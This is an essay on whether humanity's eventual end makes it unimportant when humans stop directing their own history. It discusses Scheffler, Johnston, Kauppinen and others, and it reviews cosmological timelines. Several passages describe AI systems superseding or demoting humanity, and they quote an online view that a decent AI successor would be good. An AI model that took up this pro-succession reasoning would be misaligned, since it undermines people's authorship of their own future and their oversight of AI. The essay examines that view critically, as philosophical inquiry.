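# If humanity will end anyway, does it matter when and how it stops directing its own history?

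## The argument from continuing history and the objection to it

The argument from continuing history is that much of what matters to people now depends on human history going on after them. Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, developed it in lectures at Berkeley in 2012. The eventual-end objection is that human history must stop at some point, since neither the Sun nor the stars will last forever, so an earlier stop adds little or nothing to the loss.

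The dispute matters for artificial intelligence because some writers expect AI systems to take over the direction of history from humans, and a few of them look forward to it. This report calls such an event a succession, whether or not any humans survive it. If Scheffler's argument applies to a succession, the prospect of one could reduce the value of the lives of people who will die before it happens. If the objection is right, a succession would change little except when humans stop directing history.

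### A world without births

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death. He calls this the collective afterlife when he needs to distinguish it from the religious kind, which he does not believe in. Most people take the collective afterlife for granted, and to find out how much depends on it, he imagines a world without it.

In his first attempt, he asks you to suppose that you will live a normal span but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Few people would be indifferent to this. A cancer researcher might see little point in carrying on, since a cure may be decades away and most of the people it would help will now never live. Yet she has always known that she will die, probably before anyone finds the cure, and that never stopped her. Her motivation therefore depends on other people's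 survival rather than her own.

But the asteroid also kills everyone she loves, early and all at once, and the horror of that could account for most of her reaction. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's 1992 novel *The Children of Men*. Human beings have become infertile, and when the story takes place, in 2021, no birth has been recorded for more than twenty-five years. Nobody dies early because of it, and it has no identifiable victims, only people who will never exist. James nevertheless portrays an apathetic world. Suicides have risen, and the British government runs pornography shops to keep up a flagging interest in sex. The main character, an Oxford don, tries to go on enjoying books, music and wine but seldom takes pleasure in them.

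Scheffler grants that the guesses in James's novel have no more authority than those of any thoughtful writer who wants readers to believe a story. But he finds their core plausible and stipulates it as the afterlife conjecture, which holds that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, stop seeing reason to pursue them, and become emotionally detached from them.

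An early end to humanity would clearly defeat the goals of cancer research and earthquake engineering. Writers and composers usually have an audience in mind. People who keep up a tradition, or work for the survival of a nation or community, are trying to hand something on. Scheffler also considers extending the list to activities that seem complete in themselves, such as reading a good novel or eating an excellent meal. We think of these as parts of a good human life, and our idea of a human life may already include its place in a chain of generations. He is less sure of this extension, and the conjecture does not depend on it.

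Two more ordinary explanations might account for the gloom just as well. The people in the novel may be disappointed because they grew up believing that humanity would go on. Scheffler doubts this, because he thinks that people who had always known they were the last generation would lack confidence from the outset. Or they may be afraid for themselves, because nobody will be there to feed and nurse them when they are old. Scheffler replies by imagining that preprogrammed robots would look after the last generation in comfort. He finds it incredible that people would then face the end of humanity as calmly as they now face their own deaths. Both replies rest on his sense of how people would react, and he says at the start that such conjectures are of doubtful reliability and that nobody can verify them.

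### What the dependence amounts to

People in a dying world might lose heart and be wrong to. Scheffler separates three claims that are easy to run together.

The attitudinal dependency thesis is that many things matter to us only because we are confident that others will live on after us. The evaluative dependency thesis is that many things are valuable only if others will in fact live on. The justificatory dependency thesis is that we are justified in attaching importance to those things only if others will in fact live on.

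A thought experiment about a drug shows why Scheffler needs all three theses. In it, the inhabitants of the infertile world can take a pill that makes them falsely believe humanity has a future, so that their research and traditions seem worthwhile again. Scheffler expects that most of us, considering the pill beforehand, would not think it as good as a real return of births. We would think it made people care about things that no longer deserved it. Anyone who reacts this way already accepts the evaluative and justificatory theses, at least implicitly.

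If the conjecture holds, it directly supports the attitudinal thesis. For the other two theses, it supports only the claim that we believe them, and Scheffler leaves open the possibility that we are wrong. He does not find that possibility very plausible for cancer research or work on a community's survival, but he finds scholarship harder to judge. A historian in the infertile world who lost interest in a planned study of Bulgarian military history might be making a mistake, or might have discovered something about what the study was worth all along. Scheffler leans towards the second view without insisting on it.

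None of the three theses specifies a number of years. Scheffler acknowledges on the first page of the lectures that human life will eventually end, and he asks for a long future after our deaths, not an endless one.

Some things would still matter even if humanity were about to end. Relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever in an infertile world, because such pain matters so much. Friendship would probably keep much of its importance and might gain some, although friendships draw on outside interests, which would be threatened. The collective afterlife itself would still matter to people who knew there would be none, which is why they would despair. The oddest case is games, since a player who wants to put a hotel on a Monopoly square would lose nothing on hearing of the coming extinction. The hotel matters very little, and only within the game.

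Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt both doubt that our projects would lose as much value without future generations as Scheffler supposes. Altshuler (2020), in *The Significance of Future Generations*, observes that the disagreement is often about how many projects would keep their value and how much of it they would keep. That seems right, and it means that a weaker version of Scheffler's claim can still be defended.

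Scheffler argues that nobody treats the coming death of everyone now alive as a catastrophe, whereas people would treat the absence of future generations as one. He concludes that in certain respects the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. In *Valuing the "Afterlife"* (2023), the philosopher Avram Hiller replies that James's world contains two losses at once, because the living will die and nobody will replace them. The two losses together are catastrophic, but a reaction to both cannot show which is worse.

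He illustrates this with a traveller crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. The full basket has a value of 110, either fruit alone has a value of 100, and an empty basket has a value of 0. If the apples are lost first, that loss is 10 and the later loss of the oranges is 100, so the oranges look ten times as valuable. If the oranges are lost first, the apples look ten times as valuable. The difference comes entirely from the order in which the losses are counted. We have lived with our own mortality from the start, so we always count the loss of future generations second, and it always looks enormous.

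This is a good argument against ranking strangers above ourselves. Hiller thinks it also weakens the idea that our lives depend on future generations for their meaning, but it seems less effective there. Someone who cannot say whether apples or oranges are worth more can still know that losing the last of the fruit would be a disaster, and the afterlife conjecture needs only that second kind of judgment. A point that Hiller mentions in passing and then sets aside is more troubling for the conjecture. In James's novel, society breaks down partly because people hoard goods for an old age without carers, and in Alfonso Cuarón's 2006 film of the book, the factions go on fighting even after a child arrives. Selfish fear may explain more of the gloom in these stories than Scheffler allows. Hiller advises asking social scientists, since how much people value future generations is an empirical question.

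Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, questions the evaluative side of the argument in her review of Scheffler's later book *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018). She does not find it obvious that we live more valuable lives if future generations exist than if they do not. She accepts that the wish to be needed by posterity is common but is not convinced that it is healthy.

### The end of the species and the end of authorship

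In James's infertile world, people run their own affairs, though badly, until the last of them dies, so human control over events lasts as long as the species does. AI could end that control while the species survives.

Human authorship means that human beings decide the course of their own history. Extinction ends it, but it can also end while billions of people are alive, healthy and raising children, if something else comes to decide that course. The critic and poet Adam Kirsch mentions both outcomes in his Atlantic essay *The People Cheering for Humanity’s End* (2023). He reports that some people await artificial minds that would either demote humanity to the rank we now give to animals or choose to wipe us out completely. Humans demoted in this way could survive, like animals in a well-kept reserve, without any say in the limits placed on them.

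Thomas Nagel, reviewing another of Scheffler's books in the London Review of Books, remarks that we lead our lives rather than just having them play out over time. A man under permanent guardianship may live comfortably for decades without leading his life in that sense. Human authorship is the same idea applied to the species.

Humans could stop directing their own history long before they go extinct, and this could happen in more than one way. A succession that humans knowingly decide on is a handover. If it comes about by force or slow drift instead, without a human decision, humans have been superseded.

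Whether losing authorship would do the damage that Scheffler attributes to losing posterity is a further question, and the infertility scenario cannot answer it, since nobody in that scenario loses authorship before the end. His lectures do offer some material. To value something, he argues, is to "lay claim to the future", to take upon oneself the authority to judge how things should unfold. He also describes humanity as "an ongoing historical project" that forms the background to most of our judgments about what matters. If the project passes into other hands, part of that background has gone even if the population is growing. On the other side, a cure for cancer that a machine finds still cures people, and families and many traditions might carry on under AI direction much as before. So the argument from continuing history carries over to a succession with survivors only in part, and less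 securely than to extinction. (Scheffler does doubt, in a footnote, that a new nonhuman species would seem to us as good as the survival of our own, but there he is imagining that humans have vanished.)

### The objection

Stories about the end of the world are as old as religion, but the idea that humanity will go extinct like the dinosaurs, with no divine plan behind it, is much newer. In an interview with the John Templeton Foundation, Kirsch dates this idea to nineteenth-century geology and Darwin. He concludes that if humanity is just one thing that happened to evolve, there is no absolute reason why it has to continue.

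The everyday version of the objection is similar. Martin LeFevre, a columnist who dislikes it, writes in *Finding False Comfort In Impermanence* on the New Zealand site Scoop that when he raises climate change or mass extinction, he hears that "nothing is permanent; even the sun will die one day."

Kirsch gives it a more literary form in his book *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), a survey of people who expect or welcome a world without us. Some are environmentalists who think the planet would be better off, and others are transhumanists who want technology to carry us beyond our present nature. In *The End Is Only the Beginning*, an essay in The American Scholar, Kirsch says both groups agree that *Homo sapiens* is going to disappear. In his image, the environmentalists expect humanity to fall off a ledge, while the transhumanists expect it to climb up from the ledge into something better.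 *Humanity Does Not Strike Back* (2023), Charles T. Rubin's review of the book in The New Atlantis, reports that Kirsch finds this "logic of impermanence" hard to refute.

Kirsch does not welcome extinction. In The Atlantic he writes that nearly everyone would want to put off the last day for as long as possible. In the book, as Rubin quotes him, he concedes something very close to Scheffler's conjecture, that if we knew the species would disappear in fifty years or so, the projects that give our lives meaning would become absurd. He finds the argument from continuing history forceful but cannot answer the objection to it.

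Some people discussing AI online take this reasoning further. They argue that every species eventually goes extinct, so only the timing and painfulness of our extinction are open. This need not lead to fatalism, since humanity can still guard against asteroids and settle other planets, much as a mortal person looks after their health. But an AI successor seems to be a special case, because it would be bad for humans and, on this view, good for life in general. A mortal species that refused forever to build one would be making a mistake in the long run. Humanity could then only hope for a decent successor, worth being replaced by.

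Set out in order, with nothing left to mood, the objection runs as follows.

1. Much of what matters to people now depends on human history going on after them.
2. Physical limits will end human history in any case.
3. Some generation will therefore have no human successors, whatever anyone does now.
4. A succession by AI would bring the end of human-directed history forward. It would not introduce an end where there would otherwise have been none.
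5. Bringing forward an end that is coming anyway adds little or nothing to the loss.
6. So the argument from continuing history gives little or no reason to prevent a succession, or to delay one.

The first step of this objection is to accept Scheffler's premise, which is unusually generous to him. The objection depends almost entirely on step 5, which people may accept for quite different reasons.

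The futility form of the objection is that a history which ends has no value to lose. Some versions of the argument from continuing history seem to invite it. The political thinker Hans Morgenthau, writing about nuclear war in 1961, held that people make up for their own deaths by leaving works behind them. "He may be mortal, but humanity is not," he wrote of the creative person, in a passage that Altshuler quotes. If this consolation requires humanity to be immortal, the death of the Sun removes it. But the futility form succeeds in general only if value requires permanence, in which case the long future that Scheffler asks for would not be enough. Today's cancer research would then already be worthless, with or without AI, and the people who care about it would be mistaken.

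On the equal-loss form of the objection, the loss is real but is the same size whenever the end comes. Some generation will have to live in something like James's infertile world, and an earlier end only settles which one. In his last sentence, Kirsch hopes that we are not unlucky enough to belong to the final generation, as if the amount of bad luck were fixed and the only question were which generation has it. Scheffler also cites the philosopher James Lenman, who argues that from an impersonal standpoint it makes no difference whether human extinction comes sooner or later, though he thinks each generation has reasons of its own to prefer later. The equal-loss form succeeds only if the last generation's loss would be equally great at any date and is the only loss that counts. Whatever the generations between an earlier and a later end would have enjoyed, decided or finished would then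 add nothing to the case for delay.

Someone might reject both of these and still hold that whoever hastens an inevitable end wrongs nobody. This is the excuse form, which concerns blame rather than the size of the loss. It succeeds only if inevitability cancels the complaint of the people whose history someone cut short. Rubin points out that every individual will die, and we do not take that to justify homicide. A defender must therefore either dispute that judgment about individuals or explain why a species is different. The excuse would also have to cover humans who were superseded without any say, not just those who had agreed to a handover.

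## The boy who refused homework because the universe will end

In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* (1977), a child raises the futility form of the objection. Alvy Singer, whom Allen plays as an adult, remembers his mother taking him to the doctor when he was nine because he had stopped doing his homework. He has read that the universe is expanding, and he sees no point in homework if the universe will one day break apart and everything will end. His mother replies that Brooklyn is not expanding. Dr. Flicker tells him that the end won't come for billions of years and that we must try to enjoy ourselves while we're here.

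Neither adult finds a mistake in Alvy's reasoning. If a history that ends has no value to lose, then homework and everything else people do are pointless, and a succession by AI could not take anything of value from anyone. Most viewers still think he should do his homework. It is hard to explain why without also implying that the date of the end never matters.

### Scheffler's datum

In his second lecture, Scheffler says he thinks the scene is funny because the end is so remote. If the universe were going to end soon after Alvy's natural life, the argument from continuing history would imply that the boy might have a point. The philosopher Mark Johnston, reviewing the published lectures in Boston Review, imagines that Alvy's physics book had proved that the universe would break apart in six months, which fewer people would find funny.

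Scheffler takes it "as a datum" that a remote end does not trouble us in the same way, apart from occasional bouts of Alvy's mood. He thinks that to stay calm, we need humanity to survive for a "healthy and indefinitely long period" after our own deaths.

He is not sure that we have a reason for this attitude, and he says he is open to suggestions. He speculates that we judge what matters within the frame of daily life, and that ideas such as "billions of years" require a perspective far too large for that frame, so we get confused when we try to combine the two. On this account, a remote end leaves us calm largely because we don't know how to think about it.

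This explains why we stay calm, but not whether we should. In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman distinguishes how people would react to learning that humanity will soon end from how they ought to react, and the same distinction applies to an end that is billions of years away. If we are calm only because we can't grasp a billion years, someone who could grasp it might agree with Alvy and be right.

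The philosopher David Edmonds (2025) offers another explanation in *Thought experiment 13*, a column for the New Statesman. He suggests that we keep working because the calamity is so distant and because we assume people will have found a solution by then, perhaps by settling faraway galaxies. Many people probably do think like this, but their calm would then depend on an escape that physics may not allow. Moving to another galaxy also wouldn't address Alvy's worry, which was about the whole universe.

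Hauskeller (2017) finds that our intuitions conflict. It seems preposterous that an event so far off could affect the meaning of our lives, yet if nothing we do will make any difference in the long run, we may wonder why we bother. Joshua Seachris calls this second reaction the staying-power intuition, that worthwhile things should, other things being equal, last. To argue that Alvy should do his homework, we need a better reason than the observation that most people have the first intuition more often than the second.

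### Johnston's regress

Johnston suspects that anyone who accepts Scheffler's premise will find it hard to resist Alvy's reasoning. He first argues that the bare survival of humanity would not reassure us. Humanity might survive as Mafia-like families fighting one another across the galaxy, as people whom aliens keep docile and eat, or as people who do nothing but take part in reality shows. Johnston finds these prospects as demoralizing as extinction, and in some moods more so. So if our lives need a human future, they seem to need one that contains "value-laden lives", his and Scheffler's phrase for lives in which people value things and have good reason to.

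This stronger requirement starts a regress.

1. The people of any generation can live value-laden lives only if some people after them do.
2. Human history will end, so there will be a last generation.
3. Nobody comes after the last generation, so its members do not live value-laden lives.
4. The generation before it therefore has no value-laden lives after it, and it fails the requirement as well.
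5. The same reasoning applies to the generation before that, and so on back to us and to the first human beings.

Alvy would then be right no matter when the end came. Johnston calls a requirement like this a Ponzi condition, after the fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money and collapses when new investors stop coming. Only an endless series of generations could meet it. He heard a version of it at a dinner party, where a guest said that nobody can flourish unless their children flourish. The last human beings will have no children, so this would mean that nobody has ever flourished.

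The regress arises because each generation needs the next one to flourish, not merely to exist. If existence were enough, only the last generation would fail. Requiring a longer future does not stop the regress. If every generation needed ten flourishing generations after it, the last ten would fail because too few generations follow them, and every earlier generation would fail because too few of its successors flourish.

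Johnston is unsure whether Scheffler accepts the stronger requirement. Scheffler leans towards it, since he describes humanity as a thriving enterprise and wants its long survival to be healthy. But he never says that the last generation's lives would have no value, and he allows that relief from pain would matter to them as much as ever.

That concession makes a large difference. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half the value of a generation's life is independent of later generations and half depends on how well the next generation's lives go. The last generation then loses half the value of its life, the one before it loses a quarter, and the tenth from the end loses about a thousandth. If nine-tenths of the value depends on the next generation, the loss fades much more slowly, taking forty-four generations, or some 1,300 years, to fall below one per cent. The loss would reach us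 undiminished only if all of the value depended on the next generation.

Johnston goes further and rejects Scheffler's weaker claim along with the stronger one. He argues that some goods are worth having whether or not humanity has a future, including eating and drinking, talking with friends, making love, raising children, music, dance, and telling and listening to stories. The joy people take in these things is a proper response to them and does not depend on later generations to validate it. He also sees value in helping people who are in distress now, and in being thankful for what the human race has already had. Johnston says Alvy's real problem is that he is neurotically joyless, and that Dr. Flicker gave him the right advice.

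Unlike Scheffler's speculation, Johnston's view would justify our calm, because it explains why the end of the universe cannot cancel what people have enjoyed. It also implies that we would lose less in a succession. If conversation, music and children are valuable in themselves, people could go on having them while AI systems directed history. But Johnston accepts that many long-term plans and commitments presuppose a human future. These are the part of life that a succession would put at risk, and the value of the joys he lists does not protect them.

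### A future that is long enough

In *Flourishing and Finitude*, Kauppinen (2014) looks for a version of Scheffler's view that survives the regress. To him, parts of Johnston's answer sound like what Tolstoy called the Epicurean response to our finitude, licking the honey while it lasts. He sees a lot to be said for living in the present, but finds something shallow and even desperate in giving up the ordinary sources of significance that depend on a continuing history.

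Kauppinen first asks how much future a project needs to have a point. Cancer research has some point if a single later generation benefits from it, and more if several do. Eventually, though, another generation makes no difference, and doing the research now would be just as worthwhile if 100 generations benefited as if 101 did. Kauppinen calls the span up to this stage the activity's meaning horizon. Its length varies by activity, and what happens beyond it has no effect on the activity's value.

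Kauppinen acknowledges that the meaning horizon does not stop the regress. If the generations inside the horizon have to flourish, the last of them will fail, and then each earlier one will fail in turn. So he also drops the requirement that they flourish. Many of our activities, he argues, need a realistic prospect of making a positive difference to future generations. We might benefit them, make something they can appreciate, or keep up a tradition that they will continue. We can make this difference together, so a musician whose work everybody forgets has still helped to pass on music.

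Step 4 of the regress now fails. The last generation is badly off, since much of what gives our lives direction would make little sense for its members. But the generation before can still care for them, teach them and pass things on to them, so it can lead somewhat flourishing lives. The generation before that can do better still.

Kauppinen imagines a "Reset Event" to show that making a difference matters more than survival. A catastrophe destroys every trace of human activity and kills everyone except a few babies, who are raised by friendly animals. Their descendants may build flourishing societies with something like science and art, but they inherit nothing from us except some genes. Kauppinen thinks this prospect would justify nearly as much despair as doomsday. By this reasoning, if humans survived under AI direction, their health and contentment would not be enough by themselves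 to keep our projects worthwhile. But our cures and songs could still reach them, which the Reset Event rules out. The projects most at risk would be those meant to shape human decisions, such as reforming a constitution so that later citizens can govern themselves better.

On this view, history has to last only a finite time. Suppose ten generations of 30 years are enough, so the longest meaning horizon is 300 years. If human history ends in a billion years, about 33 million generations will follow ours, and the end will reduce the point of projects only for people who live in the last 300 years. Everyone before them, including us, has the whole horizon ahead, and a second billion years would add nothing to our reasons for doing cancer research or homework.

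If humans stopped directing their history sixty years from now, we would already be living in the last 300 years, with two generations ahead of us instead of ten. A project that needs a century of human decisions would never reach its goal, and the people working on it today would have reason to care. A succession within decades therefore differs from an end in a billion years. The exact figure of 300 years matters little. Kauppinen says that an end in about 3,000 years would not affect his motivation, and if the horizon were that long, a billion years would still be ample and sixty years would fall even further short. The difference disappears only if no one's projects need more than a generation or two.

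With the same numbers, Scheffler's own version has an odd result, because it makes value depend on whether humanity in fact survives. If humanity ended in 2086, the 300 years before the end would begin in 1786, the year Mozart finished *The Marriage of Figaro*. An event sixty years from now would then reduce the value of work by people who died long ago. Kauppinen avoids this result because he requires a realistic prospect of making a difference, which Mozart had whatever happens later.

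Kauppinen only partly justifies our attitude to a remote end. He gives a principled reason why the last generation's misfortune does not spread to everyone, but his evidence that meaning horizons are finite is largely a report of his own reactions. He also leaves open why making a lasting difference matters at all. Alvy could say that a difference that lasts 300 years, or 3,000, also comes to nothing.

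### Whether value has to last

Thomas Nagel's essay *The Absurd* (1971) responds to the common remark that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. Nagel argues that if a million years is enough to stop our actions from mattering then, it should also be enough to stop the facts of that time from mattering to us now, including the fact that our actions will no longer matter.

He adds that permanence would not help. If our concerns can be absurd even though they matter now, it is hard to see how mattering in a million years would change that. The sceptic also cannot simply assert that they won't matter then. Whether they will matter then could be decisive only if that depended on whether they matter at all, and in that case the sceptic is assuming that they don't, which is the point in dispute.

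Nagel's first reply needs a qualification. An engineer who buries nuclear waste so that it stays sealed for many thousands of years has good reason to care now about what happens then. Facts about the distant future are usually irrelevant to us only because hardly any of our projects aim that far ahead. A cancer researcher's project aims at the coming decades, so nobody can use Nagel's reply to dismiss an end that falls within them.

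Brooke Alan Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, notes that Nagel rejects the standard arguments that life is absurd but thinks they point to something "difficult to state, but fundamentally correct." Nagel's criticism therefore removes a bad reason for despair without ruling out others.

Trisel looks for the source of the despair in the word "pointless", which can mean having no goal or having a goal that nobody can reach. Extinction does not leave us without goals, and it makes only some of them unreachable, such as writing a book that will influence readers for thousands of years. People can graduate, marry, travel and write books that their contemporaries read even if humanity later dies out.

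Trisel's best example of how the demand for permanence arises is Tolstoy. As a younger man, Tolstoy judged his efforts by whether he was making progress. Later he noticed that everyone would eventually forget his works, and asked why he should do anything. He thought he had discovered that human effort had always been futile. Trisel argues that Tolstoy had unknowingly added a new condition, that his works must never be forgotten. The sentence "if my works will be destroyed, my efforts will have been futile" already assumes that effort is futile unless its results last forever. Trisel adds that if a god imposed that standard on us, we would reject it as unreasonable.

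Trisel also imagines a girl who has fallen down a well and is screaming in pain. Her father learns that humanity will perish in two weeks and says there is no point in helping her. Bystanders would be disgusted with him and pull her out. Whether the rescue is worthwhile depends on whether it relieves her suffering, and two weeks is plenty of time for that. He also holds that achievements are events rather than things. Books and buildings will vanish, but it will always be true that someone wrote or built them.

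These arguments are about what we ought to think, so they work better against Alvy than any account of what we happen to feel. But Trisel takes them too far. He concludes that once we drop long-lastingness from our standards, it will not matter whether humanity endures for a long time. Some projects do need humanity to continue for a limited time, and that need does not come from an escalating standard. Trisel himself describes medical researchers who die before completing a vaccine and who may reasonably think their work wasted if nobody can carry it on. The girl in the well is in severe pain, so her rescue is among the things Scheffler's argument exempts.

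Timmerman has a better example of work that does not need posterity. Alice carves an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and the organizers allow no photographs. If she learns while carving that everyone has become infertile, the same people will still see the sculpture and enjoy it just as much. Timmerman thinks she would be misguided to value it less, though he grants that reasonable people may disagree. In Kauppinen's terms, the sculpture's horizon is one night. Timmerman also argues that people whose long-term projects have lost their point could turn to others that are just as meaningful, so doomsday need not make their lives worse overall. But this requires a suitable replacement, and an activist who wants humans to govern themselves may not find ice carving as meaningful.

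The futility form does succeed against the narrower view that life's ultimate purpose lies in a permanent future on earth. On the philosophy blog Love of All Wisdom, Amod Lele argues that humanity's eventual end undermines any such view, though it matters little for practical planning. His argument applies to the revolutionary's perfect society and to the theologian Richard Swinburne's idea that suffering makes sense because generations of cooperative effort are needed to perfect a half-finished universe. Lele says that if the perfected world will also end, it cannot justify the deaths of the children who died along the way.

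The view that only a permanent history has value also counts against welcoming a succession by AI. If it is right, the history that AI systems would go on to make has no value unless they can avoid the end that awaits us, and nothing is gained by giving way to them. The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler did suggest, in a passage that Trisel quotes, that intelligent machines might survive forever near the universe's final state and carry human values with them. Trisel doubts that this would console anyone who wants an audience, because if we program machines to clap after reciting our writings, we are really clapping for ourselves. That is a fair point about machines that do only what they are told, but it has less force against AI systems that learn from human writing and respond in ways their makers did not foresee.

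### Reasons that do not depend on our projects

Kauppinen's answer creates a problem for anyone who wants to prevent a succession. If our projects need only 300 years, they give us no reason to care about a succession 1,000 years from now. Johnston makes the related point that each person may have a self-interested reason to want humanity to continue for a few generations, but no stake in what follows.

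The gap closes if there are reasons to want a long human history that do not come from anyone's projects. Cholbi (2015) gives such reasons in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*. Scheffler connects our concern for posterity with wanting to preserve what we value and to have a personal relation to the future. Cholbi describes people with nearly the opposite outlook, who think that only experiences have value and that the right action is the one with the best results. They may not even see their own lives as continuing stories, so they do not want later generations to complete the story.

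Cholbi argues that such people would have at least as much moral reason as Scheffler's people to want humanity to go on. They think of time as a space in which value can occur, with every moment as good as any other. A longer history has room for more lives, and if those lives are good, they make the world better. These people could also sympathize with the last generation, whose members would watch their projects fail and face their own deaths with unusual clarity. Cholbi notes that this also bears on Lenman's generation-centred view of extinction.

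For someone with this outlook, the futility form is mistaken because a finite history still contains some value. Extra time always adds more, provided that people's lives in it are good, so an end in a billion years would be better than one in a thousand, and an end in a thousand better than one in sixty. Cholbi insists on that condition, arguing that if future generations would have lives barely worth living, their misery would have to be weighed in deciding whether to bring them into existence.

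He does not argue that either this outlook or Scheffler's is correct. His case would justify wanting a longer history only for people who already accept the alternative. It also supports human survival better than it supports human control of history, because a person who values only good experiences has no direct reason to mind who directs history while people have them.

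## How long the Sun and stars allow

Current estimates give people who stay on Earth roughly one billion years, because the Sun will make the planet uninhabitable long before the Sun itself dies. That is less than the billions of years Dr. Flicker assures Alvy are left in *Annie Hall*.

### The brightening Sun

A star like the Sun brightens as it ages because fusion makes its core denser, and a denser core fuses hydrogen faster. In two billion years the Sun will be about 20 per cent brighter than today.

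Earth's rocks can offset some of the extra heat. Carbon dioxide dissolves in rain, reacts with silicate rock and ends up on the sea floor, and volcanoes later return it to the air. If the reaction runs faster in a warmer climate, a brighter Sun will leave less carbon dioxide in the air, which will weaken the greenhouse effect. But plants will eventually die, from a lack of carbon dioxide if the reaction speeds up a lot with warming, or from heat if it speeds up only a little.

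Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, used a three-dimensional climate model to work out two extremes, one in which plants run short of carbon dioxide and one in which they overheat. In the first, maize and similar species reach their usual limit, 10 parts per million of carbon dioxide, in 1.35 billion years. Cacti and some water plants might manage on one part per million and so survive for 1.84 billion. In the second, the planet's average temperature passes 50°C in 1.68 billion years, too hot for most land plants, and 65°C in 1.87 billion, too hot for all of them. The paper puts the maximum lifetime of plant life at about 1.86 billion years. Lovelock and Whitfield had estimated 100 million in 1982. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) allows for chemical reactions on the sea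 floor and irregular volcanic activity, and still finds 1.86 billion years plausible and more than about one billion very likely.

People also need oxygen. *The future lifespan of Earth's oxygenated Atmosphere* (2021) projects that oxygen will fall below a tenth of its present level in about 1.05 billion years, give or take 160 million. Nobody could breathe that air, so a billion years is a fair round figure for how long people could live on Earth without special technology. But the projection depends partly on plants starving for lack of carbon dioxide, so oxygen may last longer if plants survive longer than its model implies.

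The Earth will lose its oceans next. As the air warms, water vapour will rise high into the atmosphere, where sunlight will split it and the hydrogen will escape to space. *Climate Sensitivity to Carbon Dioxide and Moist Greenhouse threshold of Earth-like planets* (2019) estimates that this process will start in 1.64 billion years and that the last ocean water will be gone within about 2.84 billion. Climate models differ considerably on the timing. Haqq-Misra and Wolf cite dates between 1.1 and 2.19 billion years from now for a runaway greenhouse, in which warming and evaporation drive each other until the oceans are gone. In about five billion years the Sun will swell into a red giant and probably swallow the Earth.

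A civilization with enough technology could put these dates off. Haqq-Misra and Wolf mention sunshades, moving the Earth to a wider orbit, and removing matter from the Sun so it burns longer. People might also settle around other stars, and the limit would then depend on how long stars shine.

### Dyson's case for life without end

In *Time without end* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson calculated that even the smallest, slowest-burning stars will use up their hydrogen within about 100 trillion years. New stars will stop forming as galaxies run out of gas. After about 10^15 years, passing stars will have pulled most planets out of their orbits, and after about 10^19 years, most stars will have left their galaxies. Any civilization still alive would have to run on whatever energy it had saved.

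Dyson thought life might continue forever. He was answering Steven Weinberg, who ended a popular book on the Big Bang with the remark, "The more the universe seems comprehensible, the more it also seems pointless." If Dyson is right, step 2 of the eventual-end objection, that physical limits will end human history in any case, is false.

He mainly assumes that consciousness depends on the structure of a brain and not on its material, so life could take on bodies suited to extreme cold. He also assumes that a creature copied at half the temperature would live the same life at half the speed. Its power use would fall with the square of the temperature, to a quarter, so each moment of experience would use half as much energy. A civilization that kept cooling down could make its stored energy last longer and longer.

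Cooling alone is not enough. As a body cools, its ability to radiate waste heat falls with the cube of its temperature, faster than its heat production, so below a certain temperature it would overheat. Dyson's solution is for the civilization to hibernate for a growing share of the time while continuing to radiate heat.

Suppose the temperature falls in proportion to t^(−p), where t is time, and the share of time spent awake falls at the same rate. Total experience is then the integral of t^(−2p), which is infinite if p is one-half or less. Total energy use is the integral of t^(−3p), which is finite if p is more than one-third. Any p between those values gives endless experience on a finite supply of energy. Dyson chose three-eighths and found that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live forever on less energy than the Sun gives off in a day.

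In 1998 two teams of astronomers announced that the expansion of the universe was speeding up. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, meaning that the energy density of empty space stays the same as the universe expands. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), showed that Dyson's plan fails in such a universe. Space would always contain faint radiation at a constant temperature, and nothing can stay colder than that without a refrigerator, which uses energy. Once cooling stops, each moment of experience takes some minimum amount of energy, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of moments.

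Their other objections hold even if the expansion slows. Hibernators need an alarm clock, and any clock will eventually break while everyone is asleep. Computers can in principle run on almost no energy, but a civilization with a finite memory must sometimes erase something, and erasing uses energy. If it never erased anything, it could only reshuffle the same data, which Krauss and Starkman do not consider life. Nor could it replenish its energy forever, because any machine built to collect matter can pull it in only from a limited distance.

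As *The Beginning and the End* (2013) recounts, Dyson accepted that his scheme fails if the acceleration continues, but argued that analog life could escape the objections to digital life. Krauss and Starkman seem to have the better of the exchange, though they assume that consciousness is a form of computation, which nobody has established. They also put their limits at 10^50 to 10^100 years, and remark that these may interest philosophers more than anyone making plans. (Dyson's cold-adapted creatures could be machines, so AI successors might outlast any human civilization.)

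### Whether dark energy is fading

Dark energy is whatever drives the accelerating expansion of the universe. Several measurements since 2024 have suggested that it is weakening. If it is, the strongest argument against Dyson is weaker too.

Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, review the evidence that dark energy is changing and judge the case "Not Proven", the old Scottish verdict. In 2025 a combination of galaxy, supernova and microwave data differed from the predictions of constant dark energy by 4.2 sigma, a measure of how far a result lies from what chance would produce. Improved supernova calibrations have since cut this to between 3.2 and 3.4. Physicists normally require 5 sigma to claim a discovery, and 3.2 corresponds to odds of only about five to one in favour of changing dark energy.

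Other results this year are similar. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, used all six years of data from the Dark Energy Survey, which mapped galaxies and exploding stars from a telescope in Chile. They found a 2.2 sigma departure from constant dark energy using the survey's data alone, and 3.0 sigma after adding outside measurements. In September, Lea's *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (2026) reported a similar result from a separate catalogue. In November, Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) described the Dark Energy Survey's final results as not quite fitting the leading theory.

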